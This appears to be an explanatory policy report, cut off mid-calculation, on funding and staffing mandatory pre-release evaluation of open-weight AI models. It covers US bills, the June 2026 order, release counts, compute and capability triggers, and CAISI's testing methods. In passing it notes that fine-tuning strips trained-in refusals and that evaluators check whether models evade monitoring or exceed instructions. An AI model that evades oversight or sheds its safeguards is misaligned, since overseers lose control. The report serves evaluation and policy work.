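# Funding and staffing mandatory evaluation of open-weight AI models before release

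## What is mandatory evaluation before open weights are released, and is it law anywhere?

Mandatory pre-release evaluation is a proposed form of AI regulation. A government agency or a government-licensed private body would test a powerful model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, before its developer makes it public. The requirement would apply to every kind of release, but it would most affect open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, the French company Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen team and the Chinese company DeepSeek all release open-weight models.

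As of early December 2026, no federal or state law in the United States requires such a test. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models, including open-weight ones, to test them, but the developers run the tests themselves and do not need approval to release the models. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would go further, but they disagree about who should do the testing.

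### Why the test has to come first

A chatbot runs on a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called the weights. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the program turns an input, such as a question, into a good answer. Most of what a developer has paid for ends up in that file. Anyone with a copy of it and powerful enough computers can run the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control. Users send requests and receive only the model's answers, so even after release the company can log requests, block accounts, add a filter or switch the model off.

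A developer that publishes weights gives up these controls over every downloaded copy. The model runs on the user's hardware with no connection to the developer. Users can also fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples), and researchers have repeatedly shown that modest fine-tuning removes the refusals a developer trained in. People still have good reasons to want open weights. A hospital can keep patient records in-house, a researcher can study the model's inner workings, and a small firm can avoid paying for each request.

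Suppose evaluators discover, two weeks after release, that a model gives a beginner real help with making a pathogen. The company can withdraw the model the same day if it runs only on the company's servers. But if the company published the weights, taking down the download page leaves copies on other people's computers and websites, and releasing a corrected version won't replace them.

The shutdown powers now before Congress run into the problem that no company can stop copies of its model that other people have downloaded. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the Department of Homeland Security would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill on the most advanced models, would let the Secretary of Commerce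 suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including its fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It seems not to cover a person with no tie to the developer who had already downloaded the weights.

A developer can respond to a review by withholding the weights only if the review happens before release. A later review can still warn software makers which weaknesses to fix and inform the decision about the next model in the same family. A review before release may miss abilities that users draw out months later with better tools and prompts.

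### What evaluators look for, and who they are

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk is a fair guide to what worries evaluators. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several ways. The model might provide help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

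That definition excludes information the public can already find in much the same form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore could not easily defend an open-weight release by pointing out that a rival's open-weight model already provides the same information.

To test for cyber risk, evaluators typically give a model flawed software and see whether it can find and exploit the flaws. For biological and chemical risk, they ask it hard questions about laboratory work, or run an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a related task with and without the model's help. For loss of control, they watch whether a model working on its own evades monitoring or exceeds its instructions. A newer concern is whether a model can do AI research unaided and so speed up the development of its successors.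 According to Rep. Whitesides's office, a bill called the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would require federal pre-deployment evaluations to test for this directly. Evaluators of open-weight models also have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, so a refusal during testing is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

The main civilian evaluator in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It became CAISSI in 2026, though press coverage in December still called it CAISI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June 2026 that Congress had never formally authorised it. CAISI therefore tests models by agreement. CNA's *AI labs should pass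 safety review to get US government contracts*, from May 2026, lists agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The list does not include Meta, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, which is a significant gap if open weights are the main concern.

Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government's body for testing frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, has had a role in measuring models' cyber abilities since June 2026. Private groups also do some of this work, including METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own.

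### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days. Under the classified process, the NSA's director decides which models are covered.

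Those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", not before public release. That sequence suits a company that opens access in stages, but it suits a developer of open weights rather badly, because publication can be the first and only stage. The benchmarking process also covers only cyber ability, so a model that helps with pathogens but not with hacking would not become a covered model.

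The order's section on frontier models also does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. Some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but the final text rules out that approach. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nonetheless describes a good deal of machinery in the order for reviewing models before deployment, which a later Congress or president could put to stricter use.

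In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. It too is voluntary and centres on internal and external auditors who assess safety, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House's SI (Super Intelligence) Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

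Practice may be stricter than these documents suggest. Hashim and colleagues remark in passing that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that in June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. Neither claim has enough support to show that a developer needs permission to release a model in the United States, and an export licence is different from a safety test.

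### The bills before Congress

The bill closest to a plain mandate is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, the Commerce Department would write rules for "covered foundation models". Developers would have to give the NSA access to each model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for abilities that enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

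Gottheimer argues for using a government agency because outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews. His companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices but would not restrict their publication.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, centres on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to assess AI developers. The July text would require the very largest developers to retain an IVO for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months. The IVO would judge the company's safety framework, governance and handling of risk more than any single model.

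Obernolte and Trahan's text gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, so a company that first serves a model from its own computers and later publishes the weights may need a new risk assessment. But the developer only has to publish its report "before, or concurrently with" the release, and nothing in the July text requires an assessor to approve the release first. An IVO with continuing access might learn of a dangerous release in advance. It would then have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order. For open weights, that safeguard works only if someone notices the risk before the upload. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November, and Hashim and colleagues still call FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three main frontier AI bills.

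The other two go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up full licensing, requiring approval before release, though it too relies on IVOs for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Senate negotiators have also drafted a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

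Pressure for a mandate has also come from outside Congress. OpenAI asked for mandatory evaluation by CAISI in a policy blueprint of June 2026. It has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells access to models that compete with free ones, although its own releases would presumably face the same tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, urged the administration in May to deny government contracts to companies whose models fail a review, a penalty that would matter to OpenAI or Google but have very little effect on DeepSeek.

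None of these proposals is law, and any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Those majorities fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump has resisted anything he thinks might hinder the industry.

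### New York, the European Union and China

New York has gone further than the federal government on disclosure. Its RAISE Act requires large developers to register with the state by 1 January 2027, and from then on to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul has also launched a state testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. It should be able to examine open-weight models closely because their weights are public, but only after release. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

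In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements but not from these duties. The European Commission's AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model, but developers do not need its approval before releasing the weights. China requires companies to register many public AI services before launch, but that system targets services more than the publication of weights.

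### Who pays, and can the work be done in time?

Passing a mandate would not by itself get any model tested. Developers will not accept an open-ended wait, so a mandate needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the review isn't finished by then. Gottheimer's bill permits deployment in that case. If an agency can complete four reviews a month and developers submit six, two models a month would eventually be released without a finished review. A 30-day extension would only delay this.

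If weights must instead stay private until the review ends, the same shortage creates a queue that grows every month. Developers would press for exemptions, and harmless models would wait behind dangerous ones. An agency could also meet its deadline by testing less, which may be the worst outcome because nobody outside would see it. If a hurried evaluation finds no dangerous ability, the evaluators may not have tried hard enough to draw it out. Under any of these rules, the public's protection depends on how many skilled people and how much computing power the evaluator has.

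The proposals differ on how to pay for that capacity. Trump's order depends on "the availability of appropriations", the money that Congress grants agencies. The July FRONTIER Act leaves developers to hire their own assessors, and its registration fees would cover only the cost of running the register. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a federal charter for AI companies, with approval before release for high-risk systems and charter fees to fund the new authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Fees are a particular problem for open weights because a developer that gives a model away may earn nothing from it directly.

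So the two questions are whether developers or taxpayers should fund the reviews and whether evaluators could finish them without delaying releases for months. Both answers depend on how much work the reviews involve, starting with how many open-weight models a law would cover.

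## How many open-weight releases would have to be reviewed?

Nine well-known developers published open-weight models on at least 19 occasions between 1 December 2025 and 30 November 2026, or about once every 19 days. A law could require anywhere from zero to tens of thousands of reviews for that same year, depending on what it counts as a release and which releases it covers.

### A year of releases

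| Developer | Open-weight releases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3.2 (1 Dec), V4-Pro and V4-Flash (24 Apr), V4-Flash-0731 (31 Jul), V4-Pro-0813 (13 Aug), V4.1-Flash (10 Sep), V4.1-Flash-1017 (17 Oct) | 6 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM 4.7 (Dec), GLM 5 (Feb), GLM-5.2 (by Aug) | 3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (27 Jan), Kimi K3 (Jul) | 2 |
| Google | Gemma 4 in four sizes (2 Apr), Gemma 4 12B (by early Jun) | 2 |
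| Nvidia | Nemotron models (Dec and spring) | 2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 (Feb) | 1 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 and three smaller models (2 Dec) | 1 |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer (10 Aug) | 1 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6 (Sep) | 1 |
| OpenAI | None (its gpt-oss models date from August 2025) | 0 |

The DeepSeek dates come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), which records updates to the company's paid service but not which weights are public. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, found the weights of three of the DeepSeek models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. The table leaves out an experimental vision model from August because its weights may not be public. Interconnects' *Artifacts Log*, a monthly recap of open models, is the main source for the Zhipu, Alibaba and Nvidia releases.

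Meta's entry is Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model whose launch the Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (August 2026). Muse Spark, which replaced Llama as Meta's flagship line in April, doesn't belong in this count because it runs on Meta's own servers. Xiaomi's entry comes from SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026).

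Nineteen releases is a minimum, and it greatly undercounts Alibaba's. The company told Fortune (2026) that it had released more than 460 open Qwen models. The first came out in August 2023, so the average is about 150 a year, or three a week. Smaller developers would add at least ten more releases, including two from the Chinese company MiniMax and others from Arcee, Liquid AI, Cohere, Zyphra, Poolside and Amazon.

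The growth seems to come mostly from new entrants. DeepSeek hasn't sped up: its log lists new models on seven dates in these twelve months and on eight in the twelve months before. But Brand and Lambert (2026), who track open releases for Interconnects, wrote in June in *Latest open artifacts (#22)* that a handful of mostly Chinese companies had dominated the field a year earlier and that many more organisations now took part. According to Picklee's *Hugging Face State of Open Source Spring 2026*, a Korean summary of Hugging Face's own report, Baidu went from almost no releases in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent released eight to nine times as many as before. American companies have joined too. Amazon released an open model called Ergo in late 2026, and Lambert and Brand said in a podcast about it that "everyone in the US seems to be releasing their own models".

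### What counts as one release?

The 19 releases contain at least 27 separate models from about 13 families, counting GLM 5 and GLM-5.2 as one family and DeepSeek's V4 and V4.1 as two. Requiring one review per family would cost the least, and it would work well enough if the models in a family had similar abilities.

Updates to released models should be counted separately, because they can make a model more capable. DeepSeek's July update to V4-Flash kept the same architecture and size and changed only the final stage of training. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, the update raised the model's score from 40 to 50 on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The larger V4-Pro scored 44, so if a reviewer had cleared the V4 family in April based on its largest model, the clearance would have been out of date by the end of July.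 DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash in October, only five weeks after the original release, and reports that the update raised its score on one test of coding agents from 31.2 to 42.3. Gottheimer's bill would require another review after a substantial modification.

Different sizes are a weaker reason for extra reviews. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) describes models ranging from one small enough for a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, to one with 31 billion parameters. Google later added a fifth size. In June it also published compressed versions of all five, which added about 20 entries on Hugging Face, according to LabIndex's *Gemma 4*, a third-party tracker. A law that treated each entry as a release would require about 25 reviews of Gemma 4 alone. Compression makes a model cheaper to run and usually a little worse, so almost all of those reviews would be wasted. Testing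 the largest version first would be a sensible shortcut, although the DeepSeek case shows that the largest isn't always the strongest.

No government could review, one by one, the fine-tuned copies that other people make. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and found 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day, or about 66,000 to 77,000 a year. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, claims more than 300,000 derivatives, perhaps because it counts copies on other sites. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its whole collection nearly doubled in a year and passed two million public models in 2025. Most fine-tuned copies involve trivial changes, though some are made to remove a model's refusals.

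*The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, tracks about 1,500 "mainline" models, meaning developers' own releases, accumulated over several years. This total suggests that a law covering every mainline model would require hundreds of reviews a year, and a law covering every model family perhaps a few dozen.

### Counting only models above a compute threshold

The simplest trigger for review is a list of named developers. Applied to the table above, it gives 19 reviews, or 27 if each model counts separately. Lawmakers have mostly preferred a threshold for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A developer can estimate this before anyone tests the model.

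The July FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same figure, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

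None of the 19 releases clearly crosses that line. A standard rule of thumb for estimating the total is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The active parameters are those the model uses on each token, and the factor of six covers the arithmetic of making a prediction and then correcting the weights. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion at a time. Moonshot built it on Kimi K2, which was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, and Willison (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, quotes the company's figure of about 15 trillion more. Six times 32 billion times 30 trillion is about 6 × 10²⁴, or 6% of the threshold. Reinforcement learning would add to this, but it would have to use about 16 times as much compute as all the training before it for the total to reach 10²⁶.

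Newer and larger models are harder to rule out. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters. Bloomberg has reported that Moonshot has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's widely used H100 training chip, the 20,000 chips would together reach 10²⁶ operations in just under five months. Moonshot also needs chips to serve its customers and run experiments, so it may never have used that much computation on one model. The best estimate for this trigger is therefore zero reviews, with Kimi K3, V4-Pro and Muse Glimmer as possible exceptions.

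The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in 2024, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. By the estimate above, Kimi K2.5's training compute was about 60% of the European threshold.

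The FRONTIER Act then sorts developers by revenue and AI development spending. A "large" frontier developer had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months, counting its affiliates. A "very large" one had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. Only very large developers must hire an IVO.

Meta, Google and OpenAI almost certainly meet the very large test, and would pass its compute requirement through their closed models. Amazon probably meets the very large test too. Nvidia and Alibaba have more than enough revenue, so their status depends on whether they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and on how much of their spending counts as AI development. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu would struggle to reach even the large category unless they have spent $1 billion, and the compute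 test may exclude them even then.

But the duties apply to frontier models, so a developer can be covered even if its open-weight releases are not. Google could be a very large frontier developer because of its closed Gemini models and still have no duties for Gemma 4, whose largest version has 31 billion parameters. Google would have had to train a model of that size on more than 500 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

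The bill names releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", and the same limit applies there. If OpenAI opened the weights of a frontier model it already sold as a service, that would add a separate release to the count. Publishing the weights of a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations wouldn't count, however capable the model was.

The July text also leaves unclear whether modified copies of a model need their own reports. The June draft applied its duties only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, as Future of Privacy Forum notes, but the July version has no revenue floor for the basic category of "frontier developer". It also counts the original training run towards a modified model's total compute. On one reading, a hobbyist who fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model would become a frontier developer and have to publish a report about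 it. On another, only the company that did the original training is covered. The Commerce Department would have to settle this by regulation. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines are clearer, since someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The bigger weakness of a compute trigger is that it gets less useful over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and a model trained partly on a stronger model's answers benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own total. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If open-weight models trained with 10²⁵ operations became dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

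### Counting only models near the frontier

A capability trigger avoids this problem by covering models according to what they can do. On the Artificial Analysis index in early August, Kimi K3 scored 57, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and DeepSeek's updated V4-Flash scored 50, the same as Gemini 3.6 Flash from Google's cheaper closed line. A trigger set at 50 would have covered those three. It would probably also cover DeepSeek's three later releases, which did better than V4-Flash on the tests DeepSeek reported for both, and perhaps Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6. That makes three to seven reviews for the year. A trigger set at 55 would have covered Kimi K3 and possibly nothing else.

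The choice of test matters just as much. Artificial Analysis revised its index in September, and Kimi K3 scored 44 in a comparison that Xiaomi cited later that month, although the model hadn't changed. A law with a threshold of 50 on this index would have covered Kimi K3 in August but not in September, so a government would need its own test, or at least an unchanging version of someone else's.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary considerably. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months in December 2025. Both estimates predate every model in the table except perhaps the first few, and the lag may be different for dangerous skills. In September, the closed models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led the revised index with 53, nine points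 above Kimi K3.

The lag makes it hard to write a capability trigger. Suppose a law requires review of any open-weight model that matches the best closed model on the day the law passes. For a few months, no open-weight model would need a review. Within a year or so, nearly every serious release would need one, including models well behind the frontier by then. Agencies would have to keep reviewing abilities that had become ordinary.

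If the review threshold instead rises with the best closed model, the number of reviews stays low, but the rule can miss dangerous models. An open-weight model that can help with a serious cyberattack is dangerous whether or not a closed model can do more, and the closed model's developer can still block accounts that misuse it. A fixed threshold tied to a specific danger, such as a level of skill at exploiting software, seems better suited to open weights than a general ranking. The number of reviews would jump when open-weight developers reached that level, but evaluators would have some warning because closed models would normally reach it first.

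For cyber skills that point may be close. DeepSeek reported CyberGym scores of 76.7 for V4-Flash at the end of July, 83.3 for V4-Pro two weeks later and 88.1 for V4.1-Flash on 10 September. These are the company's own results, and the benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, which doesn't show that it can carry out an attack by itself. Still, scores rose fast enough to matter for a capability trigger. Earlier in the year, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects (2026) called some of the alarm about open weights "fearmongering". On 30 October, after a run of serious software vulnerabilities became public, he published a post asking whether he had been wrong about open models and cyber risk.

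### Which foreign developers could a law reach?

Chinese companies made 13 of the 19 releases. A mandate that bound only American and European developers would therefore cover six: two each from Google and Nvidia, and one each from Meta and Mistral. It would miss every open-weight model that scored 50 or more in August.

The FRONTIER Act appears to cover foreign developers on paper. It applies to companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", and it treats a model as deployed once a third party can use, modify or copy it in such commerce. Putting weights on Hugging Face, an American company's site, probably qualifies. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. But a court order is hard to enforce against a company whose money and business are beyond the court's reach. Mistral sells to American customers and would have good reason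 to comply. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and a cloud business abroad, so it has something to lose. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have much less at stake in the United States and could keep publishing anyway.

European law is in much the same position. The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the market. Those powers matter to Meta, Google and Alibaba, but they would be hard to use against a company with no European office whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

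Current American practice doesn't attempt any of this. The White House's voluntary testing framework exempts open-weight models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) confirms that the exemption covers American models as well as Chinese ones. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Several news outlets reported in August that the framework would leave out Chinese models, which was correct but incomplete. The original story was Bloomberg's, reprinted by The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, and it relied on unnamed people familiar with a closed meeting on 4 August. Its headline makes the decision sound like a favour to China, but the article describes a decision to spare open-weight models in general.

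For now, the framework covers no open-weight releases, but the exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relayed American press reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open-weight models might have to undergo review after a leap in capability. Outsiders can't check how large a leap would trigger review, because the White House hadn't published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

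A voluntary scheme was never likely to attract Chinese developers, because the main reason to take part is to gain the US government's goodwill, which they have little need of. American officials have instead considered measures aimed at the people who use the models. Axios mentions a possible order from 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It also mentions the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. The department added Zhipu to the register in January 2025, and the company has kept releasing GLM models since.

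In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a report that found Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere used a Moonshot model as the base for the main model in its coding tool Cursor. The report recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

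Congress could apply a review requirement to those American users by making a cloud company or a large business submit a foreign open-weight model for testing before running it. The evaluators wouldn't need the developer's cooperation because they could download the weights themselves. But the test would come after publication, so at best it could keep a dangerous model out of American data centres and government offices.

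## What does it take to evaluate one open-weight model?

A team of five specialists could probably run existing automated tests on a new open-weight model in about a week. Adding expert attacks and a modest attempt to modify the model would bring the total to about five weeks, and a thorough investigation would take about fifteen. These are estimates, because CAISI publishes the dates of its reports but not how many people worked on them or what the computing cost.

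### How long CAISI's evaluations have taken

| Model | Model released | Report published | Days | What the evaluators tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, with two older models | Aug 2025 | 30 Sep 2025 | about 40 | 19 benchmarks, including general ability, security and censorship |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 12 Dec 2025 | 36 | 8 ability benchmarks and censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 Apr 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 | 9 ability benchmarks |
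| GLM-5.2 | 16 Jun 2026 | 8 Jul 2026 or later | 22 or more | 9 ability benchmarks, hijacking and safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 23 Jul 2026 | 7 | 2 cyber tests |

For the first of these reports, CAISI used some private benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. CAISI reused tests from that report to evaluate Kimi K2 Thinking and still took 36 days, so building tests can't explain the whole delay. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro much faster, in April and at most a week after the model's release, but it didn't test the model's safeguards and used only one cyber benchmark.

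CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. But it gives the company's market value as of 17 July, so it probably became public at least 31 days after release.

Kimi K3 is the only case in the table where the report came out before the weights. Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) between those dates, and Moonshot then released the weights (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). The two institutes ran only selected cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted.

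These gaps include the time CAISI needed to choose a model, clear a report and publish it, so they are longer than the time spent testing. They also don't show how many people did the work.

### Getting the weights and running the model

Before release, the evaluator can test the model on the developer's servers or take a copy of the weights. Remote access is quicker to arrange, but the developer decides what the evaluator may do, including whether it may fine-tune the model. A copy removes that limit, but a leak from the evaluator's computers would make the weights public early, so the evaluator needs secure machines and trustworthy staff.

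CAISI already has agreements that allow testing before release, and it renegotiated the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Arranging access might take a security engineer a few days if an agreement is in place, but without one the legal work could easily take longer than the engineering. CAISI's record gives little indication of how long arranging access would take, because it could download most of the open-weight models it has tested.

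The evaluator then has to get the model running properly. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on rented cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's own service. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users, and it used most of Z.ai's recommended settings. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for mistakes, because a badly configured model does worse on tests, which can make a model with dangerous abilities look safer than it is.

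CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has looked for contractors to take over this work. MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews* describes a notice seeking vendors that can quickly set up newly released open-weight models and run them accurately. According to CDO Magazine, vendors would also not be allowed to keep any data from the tests.

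Computing for this step is fairly cheap. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 1.6 terabytes at one byte each. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so the model needs two servers. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the 16 chips cost about $8,000 a week.

### Automated tests

Most of CAISI's testing is automatic. A program gives the model a task, lets it use tools, and scores the result. To test cyber skills, CAISI uses 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It also uses ExploitBench, which tests whether the model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

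CAISI capped each capture-the-flag puzzle at one million "weighted" tokens, a count in which the tokens the model reads count for less because they are cheaper. If the model used the full allowance on all 285 puzzles, a single pass would cost about $1,000 at DeepSeek's price of $3.48 per million output tokens. On the same assumption, a pass through the 489 programming problems in SWE-Bench Verified, which had half that allowance each, would cost about $850.

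Security companies report similarly low costs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes an experiment in which the Israeli firm A Security had models look for 14 flaws planted in test websites. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, or about $11 for 13 flaws, and GLM 5.3 cost $10.49 per confirmed flaw, or about $126 for 12. Those totals exclude the cost of the initial site scans and of coordinating the attack.

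CAISI combines the results with a method based on item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, then assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's scale, a model's odds of solving a task increase tenfold with every 400 points. V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus had about three times the odds. The method also lets an evaluator run only some of the tasks and estimate the rest, as CAISI did for V4 Pro's capture-the-flag score. Using fewer tasks makes the estimate less precise. UK AISI and CAISI reported a wider margin of error for Kimi K3 because they had results from only the 41 ExploitBench tasks.

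An evaluator can't rely on the developer's own scores instead of running these tests. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were private, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained on them.

### Elicitation

A model's first score is often not its best. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. CAISI's mathematics results for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without a prompt supplied by the developer. Gains can be larger in long tasks, where the model depends on the software around it. CAISI used a simple ready-made agent for most of its tests, so a determined user might well get better results.

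Repeating the test is a form of elicitation too. The two institutes gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at attacking "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it succeeded once. If its true success rate is 10%, a single attempt would have missed this ability nine times out of ten. Even ten attempts had about a one-in-three chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, an evaluator would need 29 attempts:

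n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4

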